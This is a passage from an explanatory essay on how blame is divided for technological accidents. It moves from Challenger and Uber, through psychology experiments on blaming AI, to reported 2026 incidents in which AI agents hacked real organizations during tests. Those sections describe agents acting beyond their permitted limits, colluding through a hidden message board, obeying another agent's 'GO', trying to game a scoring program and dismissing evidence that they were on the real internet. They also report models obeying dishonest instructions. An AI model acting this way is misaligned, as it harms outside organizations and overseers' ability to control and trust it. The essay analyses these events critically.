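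Organizations were at fault in all five cases, but the worst consequence they faced was usually financial. Criminal courts concentrated on individuals, most of whom had little power. This doesn't prove that prosecutors were biased, because it is easier to show that an operator looked at a phone than what a board of directors knew, and the evidence against a particular executive may be too weak. Still, people with more control over the risk often had less to fear from a criminal court.

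### What inquiries can miss

The Challenger engineers made a mistake that researchers who study accidents can easily repeat. On the evening before the launch, they discussed the temperatures of only the flights with damaged O-rings and saw no clear pattern, because damage had occurred on both cold and warm days. When the Commission later added the flights without damage, the danger of launching in the cold became clear. All four flights below 65 degrees had damaged O-rings, compared with only three of the twenty warmer ones.

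Accident researchers mostly study disasters, and their inquiries often find tight deadlines, ignored memos and small budgets. But many organizations with all of these never have a disaster, and researchers cannot tell how much each feature raises the risk without counting those organizations too. The Challenger engineers had the same problem when they looked only at flights with O-ring damage. The Therac-20 provides a useful comparison because it had the same software error as the Therac-25 but injured nobody, which is strong evidence that its hardware interlocks mattered.

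Hindsight creates another difficulty. An investigator who knows that the O-rings failed can pick Ray's memos out of thousands of documents, but his colleagues received them along with warnings about many parts that never failed. Experiments have shown that knowing an outcome makes it seem more predictable. Landsberg wrote that the Tempe crash was predictable "except for the exact time and place", and he may be right, but he wrote it after the crash. It is fairer to judge the people involved on evidence from before the event. Thiokol's engineers gave their advice before the launch, so criticizing the managers for not heeding it does not depend on hindsight.

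The rules of an inquiry also affect what it finds. By law the NTSB does not assign blame, though newspapers and prosecutors may treat its "probable cause" as a verdict on who was most at fault. People suing for damages cannot use its reports as evidence. A criminal court judges only the defendants before it, and a settlement usually ends a case before anyone has to testify. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that the Therac-25 accidents never had an official investigation, so only partial information exists about how AECL managed its software.

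Investigators also tend to look for causes that somebody can fix. The NTSB could recommend that Arizona review safety plans before allowing tests, and that Uber finish building a system to manage risk, but it could not address a recommendation about competition between car companies to anyone. Official reports are therefore likely to include a missing rule but may leave out market pressure, even where it contributed just as much.

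## Experiments and surveys on whom people blame

After the Uber crash and the Horizon scandal, courts punished people who had little power over the technology. Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people judge similarly. In most experiments, people recruited online read a short invented story and rate how much each party is to blame. The ratings measure how people assign blame, not who deserves it. A participant who spends a few minutes on one paragraph may judge differently from a juror who sits through a trial.

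### Drivers and their automated cars

Awad and Levine (2020) ran five studies on cars in which a human and a machine share control. In most of the stories, one drives, the other monitors and has to step in if the driver makes a mistake, and the car kills a pedestrian. When the driver was on a safe course and the monitor swerved into the pedestrian, participants blamed the monitor, whether it was the human or the machine. When the driver headed for the pedestrian and the monitor did nothing, both had made a mistake, and participants blamed the human more, by about 17 points on a 100-point scale in a study of 786 people. Participants also blamed a machine driver less when a human was monitoring it (57 points) than when another machine was (68 points).

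The human received more blame than the machine in all five studies, but the gap was smaller in the later ones. It was about 11 points when the story looked like a newspaper article, and 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Awad and Levine concluded that juries might be too lenient with car manufacturers and that federal safety rules might be needed, but a gap of less than three points is weak support for a prediction about juries.

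The driver in the stories above could have prevented the death. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) used a story in which the crash was much harder for the driver to prevent. A car drives itself for a long time, suddenly asks the driver to take over, and crashes. Each of the 250 participants read one of five versions. In one, the driver was paying attention. In the others, the driver was looking at the car's entertainment system or daydreaming, for a shorter or longer time.

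Participants held the driver far more responsible than the car (by about 65 points) or its manufacturer (by about 56 points). They understood that a distracted driver was less able to avoid the crash, but they didn't hold the driver less responsible as a result. It also mattered little whether the driver had chosen to look for a podcast or had started thinking about dinner without meaning to.

This is hard to reconcile with Murray and colleagues' finding that people judge forgetfulness mainly by whether the person had an adequate opportunity to remember. The difference may arise because Beckers and colleagues asked about responsibility in a broad sense that included a person's role. Some participants may have given the driver a high score because watching the road was the driver's job, just as Hart's sea captain was responsible for his passengers. They may not have thought that the driver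 deserved condemnation. Even so, the results suggest that the public would often put a driver in the moral crumple zone.

### Users, AI agents and developers

The car studies leave out cases in which someone gives an AI agent an instruction and the agent may choose how to carry it out. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on such cases with British and American participants. All five use a story in which somebody hacks bank accounts and the customers lose money. The table gives the average blame, out of 100, in four versions of the story.

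| What happens | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A human orders an AI to hack accounts | 87 | 47 |
| An AI orders a human to hack accounts | 87 | 57 |
| A human asks an AI to make money, and it decides to hack accounts | 50 | 74 |
| An AI asks a human to make money, and he decides to hack accounts | 94 | 26 |

When both parties knew about the crime, participants blamed the human more, whether he gave the order or carried it out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse. When the request was harmless, participants put most of the blame on whoever chose the crime. In another version, the AI decided by itself to seek power and then to steal, and the user had asked for neither. Participants still gave the user 49 points, which is hard to justify given what the user controlled or knew. Some may simply have chosen a number near the middle of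 the scale.

Another experiment also measured blame for the developer. In one version, the developer's tests showed that the AI could attack banks, and the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. In another version, the developer never ran the tests. Participants blamed the developer about equally in both, although the Model Penal Code would call the first developer reckless and might call the second only negligent. The user's request also differed between the two versions, so the comparison isn't perfect.

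Adding the developer lowered the user's blame but hardly affected the AI's. Describing the AI as two components, a language model that plans and a tool that acts, had a similar effect. When the user had only asked for money, the user's blame fell from 50 points to 28. Nobody had told participants that the scores had to add up to a fixed total. This resembles the problem of many hands, except that some of the contributors are software.

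The clerk who told the agent to clear the backlog also made a harmless request, so participants might blame the agent more than they blame her. But Carro and Lagnado did not include an employer who chose the agent and set a deadline, so their results don't show how much participants would blame the insurer.

When nobody knows whether a person or their AI teammate made a mistake, people may put more of the responsibility on the person. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) described a two-member team at a bank that had mishandled loans, for example by discriminating against applicants. Some participants read that an employee's teammate was another person, and others that it was an AI. Across four studies with about 1,800 people, participants held the employee 7 to 14 points more responsible when the teammate was an AI, even when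 they had to imagine being the employee themselves. They seemed to reason that an AI has less autonomy, so the human must have been the one with a real choice.

Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publicly commit to their analysis beforehand. Still, their finding is compatible with Carro and Lagnado's. Readers of the hacking story knew that the AI had chosen the crime, while readers of the bank story did not know who had gone wrong. If that explains the difference, logs showing that the insurer's agent chose to deny the claims could reduce how much people blame the clerk, and she would lack that protection if the logs were missing.

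### Seeing a mind in the machine

People may also blame a machine more if they think it has a mind. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, based five stories on real incidents, such as a photo service that labeled Black people as gorillas, and had 180 participants divide responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. On average, they assigned 40 percent to the programmer, 35 percent to the company, 17 percent to the government and only about 8 percent to the AI.

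Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share of the blame. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of mental abilities was associated with about 4 percentage points more blame for the AI and 3 fewer for the company. This doesn't show that seeing a mind causes the shift, and because the shares had to add up to 100, a larger share for the AI necessarily left less for others. Joo therefore ran two experiments. In one, some participants read that the AI was a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and had a dog. The experiments supported the view that seeing a mind in an AI increases the blame it receives, but the evidence that companies are blamed less as a result is less certain.

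Earlier experiments with robots had similar results. According to *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for a failed task. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies could exploit this tendency by blaming their failures on an AI "agent". The danger is real, but if Joo's results are typical, most people still assign the machine only a small share of the blame.

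A court cannot assign even that share to an AI, because an AI is not a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied where the share would go instead in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*. In their study, 199 Americans acted as jurors in two of four invented cases, one of which was a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, its deployer and the AI itself, and 36 percent gave the AI some of it. The researchers then explained that the AI could not bear fault and asked the jurors to divide it again among the other three.

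In 27 to 73 percent of the answers that had assigned blame to the AI, some of that blame shifted to the victim or the user, depending on how the shifts are counted. Counting them is difficult because removing the AI can raise the victim's share even if the juror hasn't changed her mind about anyone. Suppose she assigns 10 percent of the blame to the victim, 20 to the user, 40 to the deployer and 30 to the AI. If she then removes the AI and keeps the other three in the same proportions, the victim's share rises to 10/70, or about 14 percent. A victim who lost $100,000 would then receive about $86,000 instead of $90,000. In a state that bars recovery by any victim who was partly at fault, he would receive nothing in either case.

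The experiment had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without hearing about the AI's legal status, so some of the change may come from people answering inconsistently. Still, the result shows that giving people who blame a machine the usual reply, that a machine cannot be guilty, does not ensure that they will blame its owner instead.

In the last part of the experiment, the jurors learned a legal rule and could watch a calculator turn their percentages of fault into payments. They rarely moved a party across a threshold at which the payment changed sharply, and those who did gave other reasons. Real juries may behave differently. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues cite a study by Best and Donohue, which found that juries were less likely to judge a victim mostly at fault in places where such victims receive nothing than in places that only reduce their compensation.

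### Honesty when a machine does the work

Giving a task to a machine can also change how people behave before any harm occurs. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid 597 Americans to report ten rolls of a die, at one cent per point reported. An honest report earned 35 cents, and reporting all sixes earned 60. Participants either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it.

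| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| They told the program what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| They chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate, and the percentages among those who did were almost the same. Köbis and colleagues explain the results by the discomfort people feel when they see themselves as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial toward profit can leave the details to the machine, while someone who writes a rule to report every 1 as a 6 has to spell out the lie.

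These results are some of the best evidence for Wiener's suspicion that people use machines to avoid responsibility for their decisions. They cannot prove the motive in any one case, since a manager who sets a vague target may want deniability or may only be in a hurry. But because the researchers assigned people to the different methods at random, the fall in honesty came from the method and not from the character of the people using it. The dial's design, which no participant controlled, helped cause the cheating, but each participant who cheated still chose a setting.

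However, the dial is a poor match for the clerk's instruction. When 390 other people wrote instructions in ordinary language, only about a quarter asked for any cheating, roughly the same share as among people who set explicit rules. There was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked human helpers to. In a similar experiment on taxes, people wanted a machine to declare about 83 percent of their income and a human to declare about 85 percent.

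Humans and machines differed far more in how they responded to dishonest instructions. About half of the human helpers refused to cheat fully on the die rolls, although they would have earned more by complying. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time, and Llama 3.3 79 percent. An explicit ban on false reports, added to the end of the user's message, worked best at stopping the models. Companies have since replaced these models, so the percentages may be out of date. But an organization still loses a safeguard when it replaces an employee who would refuse a dishonest order with software that obeys.

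*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation made people more cooperative in a game where a group has to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss, so delegation does not always make people behave worse. People can also behave worse when they delegate to other people rather than machines. The same article describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who had to share money through a human agent tended to choose the agents who gave the least away.

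### Metaphors, outcomes and remedies

Writers who compare an AI accident to the sorcerer's apprentice presumably hope to influence how readers see it. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky published a test of whether a metaphor can do this. Participants read about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Of those who read that crime was a beast ravaging the city, 71 percent proposed tougher enforcement, such as more police and prisons, compared with 54 percent of those who read that it was a virus. More people in the virus group suggested social reforms. Few participants thought that the metaphor had influenced them.

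Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the test in 2014 in four experiments. They added a version without either metaphor and, in two of the experiments, asked for people's opinions both before and after they read the text. Reading about crime made people favor enforcement more, but the metaphor made no difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with new studies that again found an effect. These results suggest that one word can sometimes change what people recommend, but not reliably.

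None of these experiments used a whole story like the apprentice's. A researcher could test the effect of that story by giving all participants the same account of the denied claims, after one group had read Goethe's ballad, a second had read a tale in which the magician exploits his pupil, and a third had read no story. If readers of the ballad blamed the clerk more than the other groups did, this would suggest that the fable influences whom people blame.

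Hindsight affects judgment more reliably than metaphor does, and it also misleads accident investigators. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24 percent thought the risk justified it. Other participants learned that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed, and 57 percent of them called the city negligent.

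Outcome bias differs slightly from hindsight bias because it affects how people rate a decision even when they know exactly what the odds were. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed this in 1988 with a story about a surgeon who performs a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients. Participants rated the decision more highly when the patient survived than when he died, although the surgeon knew the same facts in both versions. People who hear about thousands of denied claims are likely to judge the insurer's manager more harshly than a rival who took the same risk and was lucky.

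In a 2023 article, the behavioral scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein contrasted "i-frame" remedies, which try to change individuals, with "s-frame" remedies, which change the rules and incentives people live under. They argued that their own field had concentrated too much on individuals, and that this had suited companies that wanted to avoid regulation. One of their examples was the oil company BP, which promoted the idea that each person should calculate a carbon footprint.

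Several experiments support their worry. In 2019 Loewenstein, David Hagmann and Emily Ho found that people were less willing to back a carbon tax if they could also choose a mild measure that enrolled households in green energy by default. The researchers prevented this by telling people how little the mild measure would achieve and playing down the cost of the tax. In a later paper, *Costly Distractions*, Hagmann, Chater and others ran two preregistered experiments with 1,800 people. Participants who read about policies aimed at individuals were more likely to hold individuals responsible for solving the problem than those who read about taxes and mandates.

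Other evidence goes against Chater and Loewenstein. Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber reported in 2021 that attention to personal behavior rarely reduced support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. The effect probably depends on whether people see the personal measure as a substitute for the policy or as a first step. These experiments were about climate change, pensions and public health, so applying them to AI is a guess. But an insurer that responded to the denials by training its clerks to write better instructions would offer the kind of remedy that worried Chater and Loewenstein.

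### What the public and practitioners say

The public blames developers and companies as well as the individual closest to the harm. In a survey by Lima and colleagues, which Nguyen, Xu and colleagues cite, people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. The legal scholar Valerie Hans found that jurors held companies to a higher standard of conduct than individuals but were also suspicious of injured people who sue.

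Whom people blame also depends on the options they are given. Joo's participants could assign responsibility to the government and gave it about twice as much as the AI. Most of the other experiments did not offer a regulator as an option, and none offered competition. The results of these other experiments can't show that people overlook structural causes, because participants could not rate those causes.

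Interviews let people name causes that a questionnaire leaves out. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, reanalyzed 27 interviews with AI professionals, of whom 13 had a technical background, 7 a legal one and 7 a mixed social and technical one. They combined these with 15 academic papers and sorted the obstacles to accountability into nine categories, which fall into three groups:

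- Structural obstacles are responsibility spread across many people and companies, actors that nobody can punish, and unclear or unknown rules.
- Technological obstacles are systems that nobody can explain or trace, machines with no moral understanding, and systems that act or change too quickly for people to oversee.
- Normative obstacles are shifting the blame, describing AI as inevitable or uncontrollable, and putting profit first.

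Many interviewees mentioned organizational and structural causes without being given a list to choose from. One said that startups take risks because they expect the market to watch only large companies. Another compared AI developers to Boeing blaming a supplier. An engineering manager could not imagine how to punish an AI, because "we cannot put an algorithm to jail."

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible however hard people try. An AI can't be held accountable because it can't feel punishment, but that doesn't mean no human can answer for what it does. One of their interviewees, a computer science professor, pointed out that if a dog bites you, you sue its owner. The researchers accept that people could overcome most of the obstacles to accountability by changing rules or incentives.

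The researchers chose the interviewees through LinkedIn and personal contacts and conducted the interviews for a broader project, so the number of passages in each category does not show how common an obstacle is in the industry. However, in 20 passages, interviewees described people who build or run AI systems without knowing the ethical guidelines and professional standards for their work, a problem that none of the 15 academic papers discussed. If the insurer's staff were in that position, another standard would not have protected the claimants unless somebody had also made sure that the staff knew about it.

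## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 show

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' computer systems without being asked to. The companies or their contractors were testing how well the models could hack, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards for the tests. Like the insurer whose agent denied every claim, they set a task and got a result they had not intended. The AI companies' public explanations show where companies place responsibility when their own agents do harm.

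### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave hacking exercises to tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately and without internet access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

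Many of the agents could not solve their exercise and were looking for a way to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most already had the answer but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

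Some agents expressed doubts in their written reasoning. One noted that it should not harm real systems, paused, and went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others called the activity unethical and did not take part. We would blame a person who behaved like the first agent, but no one can hold an agent accountable, so it is more useful to ask why it treated another agent's message as permission. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions.

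OpenAI named three causes of the incident. Its models had behaved in ways that conflicted with their assigned tasks, it had not extended the safeguards it uses for customers to all its internal tests, and it had responded poorly to early warnings. The technical report that OpenAI published on the same day, August 26, makes it possible to follow those warnings:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission.
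- On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to a hacking test and learned that agents were using an improvised message board, but the people on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On July 5, after the agents' activity had crashed a shared service, OpenAI opened a security incident. The leaders in charge did not grasp the significance of the messages, and testing resumed two days later.
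- From July 11 to 13 the agents broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it.
- On July 20, after another alarm, OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. It told the public the next day.

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack eight days after the attack ended, and more than three weeks after staff decided not to stop a test in which agents were already acting outside their permitted limits. Whether those staff were negligent depends on what they could have expected and whether they had the authority to stop the test. OpenAI is now writing clearer rules on who can stop or restart a test, which suggests that this had been unclear.

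Like the Rogers Commission's emphasis on poor communication before the Challenger launch, OpenAI's explanation is generous to leaders, who could have set rules for passing such warnings upward. OpenAI's technical report says only that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its shorter post admits a fault by saying they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

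The missing safeguards are stronger evidence against OpenAI than the missed signals, because judging them depends less on hindsight. The company already used programs that read a model's reasoning and flag dangerous behavior on much of its other work. It estimates that the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI's reason for removing other safeguards, that they would hide what a model can do, doesn't explain why nobody was monitoring the tests, since it now requires monitoring in tests of its most capable models and still runs them.

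Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as believing there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. He is very probably right, but the absence of malice does not rule out recklessness or negligence.

### One contractor for several companies

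Irregular, an Israeli start-up, tests AI models for leading developers by having them attack made-up companies. In some of its tests, the models had access to the real internet without Anthropic's or Google's knowledge. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organizations during such tests, and Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had done the same. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) also connects Irregular with the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI describes that as an internal test.

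Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had entered the systems of three real organizations. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to have the same name as the invented target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real computers. In the last, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

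Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. It had told the models that they had no internet access, and neither company knew that this was false. The case is a version of the problem of many hands, with two firms instead of many employees, but neither firm had a good reason for not knowing. Anthropic acknowledged that either one could have checked the connection before the tests or read the records more thoroughly afterwards.

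Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with a "blameless" style of review. It clearly accepted forward-looking responsibility, though it could easily have avoided this by pointing to Irregular's share of the fault. But "as if" leaves culpability open. A blameless review avoids assigning fault so that staff will report mistakes without expecting punishment, which also means outsiders can't learn from it whether anyone was careless.

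Google said much less. In May, Gemini guessed a password to enter one real company's service and used login details it had found online to enter two others. Irregular told Google in late July, and the public learned of it on September 18, when Google confirmed a report in the Wall Street Journal. Google said it had made sure the three companies knew, and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* adds that Google notified the authorities. Google saw no need to tell anyone else because the model had done no damage and had stopped each time. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google also said its safety checks had worked as intended.

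That may be a fair description of how Gemini behaved once it was inside, but it does not cover the test itself, which was not supposed to reach real companies. A locksmith's trainee who lets himself into the wrong house and leaves when he sees family photographs has behaved fairly well, but the homeowner would still want to know who gave him the address. During the seven weeks of public silence, other companies also had less reason to look for the same fault in their own tests. Anthropic began its search only because OpenAI had published.

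*Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the contractor Irregular, attributes the best-documented case to "human oversight". An engineering team chose the name of the made-up company and missed a little-known website with the same name. Irregular argues that the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because the real site was so poorly protected that most advanced models could have broken into it. Irregular has since set up a team to challenge its assumptions about security and plans to recheck invented names before every run. The Record noted that Irregular's post did not give the number of incidents.

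Irregular also says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests, which involves at least thousands of simulations. It doesn't present this as a cause of the mistake or explain who sets the schedule. If developers who want to release a model set the schedule, it could be equivalent to the insurer's Friday deadline, but Irregular's account doesn't show that a slower test would have caught the error.

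Irregular's role partly explains why several companies had the same trouble at about the same time, which the comparison with Goethe's apprentice could not. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the Claude cases a problem in the testing supply chain rather than four separate model failures. Irregular's mistake became a problem for the industry because rival companies had hired the same firm. But Irregular controlled the tests and each developer could have inspected them, so the cause is less structural than it first appears.

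### Anthropic changes its explanation

In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models, which had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. By September, it had found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed, and had widened the search to about 481 million records. It had also changed its view of the models, reporting that they had shown biased reasoning, by dismissing evidence that they were on the real internet, and recklessness, by continuing with a task even though it could cause harm.

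The new conclusion came from experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 at different points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but acted much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Opus 4.7 responded better, attacking significantly less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

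They also reran the research model that had stopped on its own, which Anthropic had cited in July as grounds for cautious optimism. It kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its good behavior may have been luck. Google's assurance about Gemini calls for similar caution, since a model that stopped once might not usually stop.

Another case suggests that an open internet connection does not fully explain the incidents. In August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions in a test that deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions this case and traces the models' behavior to how the company trains them. Models learn by attempting many practice tasks, some of which accidentally reward cheating. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing practice tasks faster than it could check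 them, and in some cases human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks to see how they would affect its behavior. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the company's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree. But the later assessment found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and the bias did not become more common during training. Flawed tasks are therefore a plausible but unproven contributor.

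Even so, the experiment shows why "the model did it" and "the company did it" can both be true. A company chooses the tasks and decides how many people check them, and these choices belong to the training layer of Hilbert's scheme. An account that stops at the model's recklessness leaves out why the company was adding tasks faster than it could check them, which is important for assigning blame. Anthropic describes the strain but doesn't explain what caused it.

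### What the accounts leave out

The main accounts differ in how much they cover.

| Company | Causes it named | What it did afterwards | What its account leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its models; missing safeguards in tests; slow response to warnings | Monitored its tests, isolated them better, paused some training | Why it had left the tests unmonitored |
| Anthropic | A misunderstanding with Irregular; later also its models | Set rules for outside testers, added live monitoring, paused some training | Why training tasks outran the checks on them |
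| Google | Gemini took real sites for part of the test | Made sure the three companies knew | Its own supervision of Irregular |
| Irregular | An unlucky name; internet access left on | Expanded its review of test records | Who sets its short schedules |

Meta publicly blamed a misconfiguration and said that its model had not escaped a secure test environment or carried out an advanced attack.

None of these companies named competition as a cause. That is only weak evidence that competition played no part, because a company investigating itself looks for things it can fix, and admitting that it had rushed to beat a rival could be expensive in court. The accounts also mention no employee at fault, no dismissal and no fine. After the Uber crash, blame fell on the safety driver. Nobody had an equivalent role in these incidents, and so far the known consequences for the companies are delays,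 extra work and bad publicity.

Outside investigators have learned far more about the agents than about the people in charge of them. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and saw more than a thousand complete records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. Their task did not include OpenAI's own investigation, its remedies, or the earlier events in training. They could therefore establish what 700 agents did in July but not why OpenAI's staff let the test continue in June.

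METR has since called for independent investigations that trace misbehavior to particular training runs and examine whether a developer's remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. METR's agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and lets employees share confidential information, so it may reveal more about decisions inside the company.

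Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked about those decisions in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Casar 2026). He called the company's answers to his earlier questions insufficient. He asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity before July 23, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. An investigator would need to answer these questions before calling anyone negligent. Casar also observed that nothing in the company's reply suggested it would have found the incidents on its own. In Bovens's terms, Casar is a forum, but a weak one, because a single member of Congress can embarrass a company but cannot compel it to answer.

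The incidents are too few and too similar to show how often agents cause harm. In each one, someone had told a model to hack something. Anthropic's first search found unauthorized access in about one run in 23,500, but it missed a case, so the true rate is uncertain. Such behavior should be rarer in ordinary use, where the instructions are different and the safeguards are on. A search for unauthorized access would also miss the harm done by the clerk's agent, which used permissions the insurer had given it.

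### Whether a company can slow down alone

The companies rarely mentioned competition when explaining the incidents, but they emphasized it when discussing what to do next. In its August post, Anthropic distinguished between pacing inside a company, which means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict, and pacing across the industry, which is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. It said the second requires cooperation between companies and government. Many of its employees and some of its senior leaders had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking for such coordination. In September, Amodei made a similar case in the essay that De Backer criticized, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him.

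These appeals rest on the same reasoning as the race between two insurers. Anthropic had already acted on that reasoning in February, when, as Semafor reported at the time, it dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic either took the pressure seriously or wanted more freedom, and an outsider cannot easily tell which. In either case, the new rule makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to take risks.

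OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026, without any agreement between them. OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and on August 26 its largest planned training run was still on hold. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was the second of the leading developers to reveal a pause, having suspended its riskier training tasks and outside hacking tests of unreleased models for several weeks.

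Anthropic had also slowed down in the spring, before anyone knew of the incidents. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of the tasks as faulty. In a separate security effort, it moved about 150 engineers from products to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features.

These pauses refute the strongest version of the structural claim, that competition makes it impossible for a company to slow down alone, but not a more modest version. The summer pauses were partial and lasted weeks, and they came when the two leading rivals had the same problem, so each could expect the other to be busy with repairs. Stopping to fix a fault may also be good business if the alternative is another break-in. A better test would be a company that stayed behind its rivals for a year because its safety research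 was not ready. OpenAI came somewhat closer to that in late September, when it paused again after another incident and, according to Reuters, shelved the planned October release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

Critics suspect that calls for coordination excuse the people who make them. A chief executive who says that everyone must slow down together can keep building in the meantime and blame the lack of an agreement. Casar complained that Anthropic had not said whether it would keep working on self-improving AI before it could guarantee that such incidents would not happen again. De Backer objected to Amodei's essay on similar grounds.

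The critics' suspicion is reasonable, but it proves less than they think. A company that asks for a binding rule on itself and its rivals is trying to change the structure, and in the race example a well-meaning firm should do that. The company should be judged by whether it also takes the steps that need nobody else's consent. After Amodei's essay, Anthropic committed itself to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. They could make these promises without a treaty. Agreement on the pace of development is harder to get, especially from a government that opposes limits. Donald Trump had rejected limits by then, saying he was more worried about the United States losing its lead over China. A president or a legislature could still change conditions that no company controls.

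Competition is also a poor excuse for most of the mistakes in these incidents. It takes little time to check whether a test is connected to the internet, or to read an alarm and stop a single test. OpenAI already had the monitoring it failed to use. If Anthropic added training tasks too quickly because rivals were close behind, that would be a better example of structural pressure. But Anthropic has not said this was the reason, and in April it set aside a month to fix the tasks.

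## How courts and laws divide responsibility

When a harm has many causes, a court has to decide who pays for it. If nobody has to pay, the victim bears the loss. By December 2026, five months after the attack on Hugging Face, several states had sued OpenAI, a federal agency was demanding documents and testimony, and senators had proposed new rules for AI agents. Most of the lawsuits rely on older rules about careless people, faulty products, employers and criminals.

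### The price of a precaution

In most negligence claims, the victim has to show four things: a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury the law recognizes, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, listed these for congressional staff in October (Keith, 2026, in *Panel*). In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand turned the test for reasonable precautions into a formula, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Under his formula, a party is careless if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent.

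Suppose a trial of the claims agent on bulk decisions would cost $200,000 and would remove a 1 percent chance of a $50 million loss. The trial is then worth

0.01 × $50,000,000 = $500,000,

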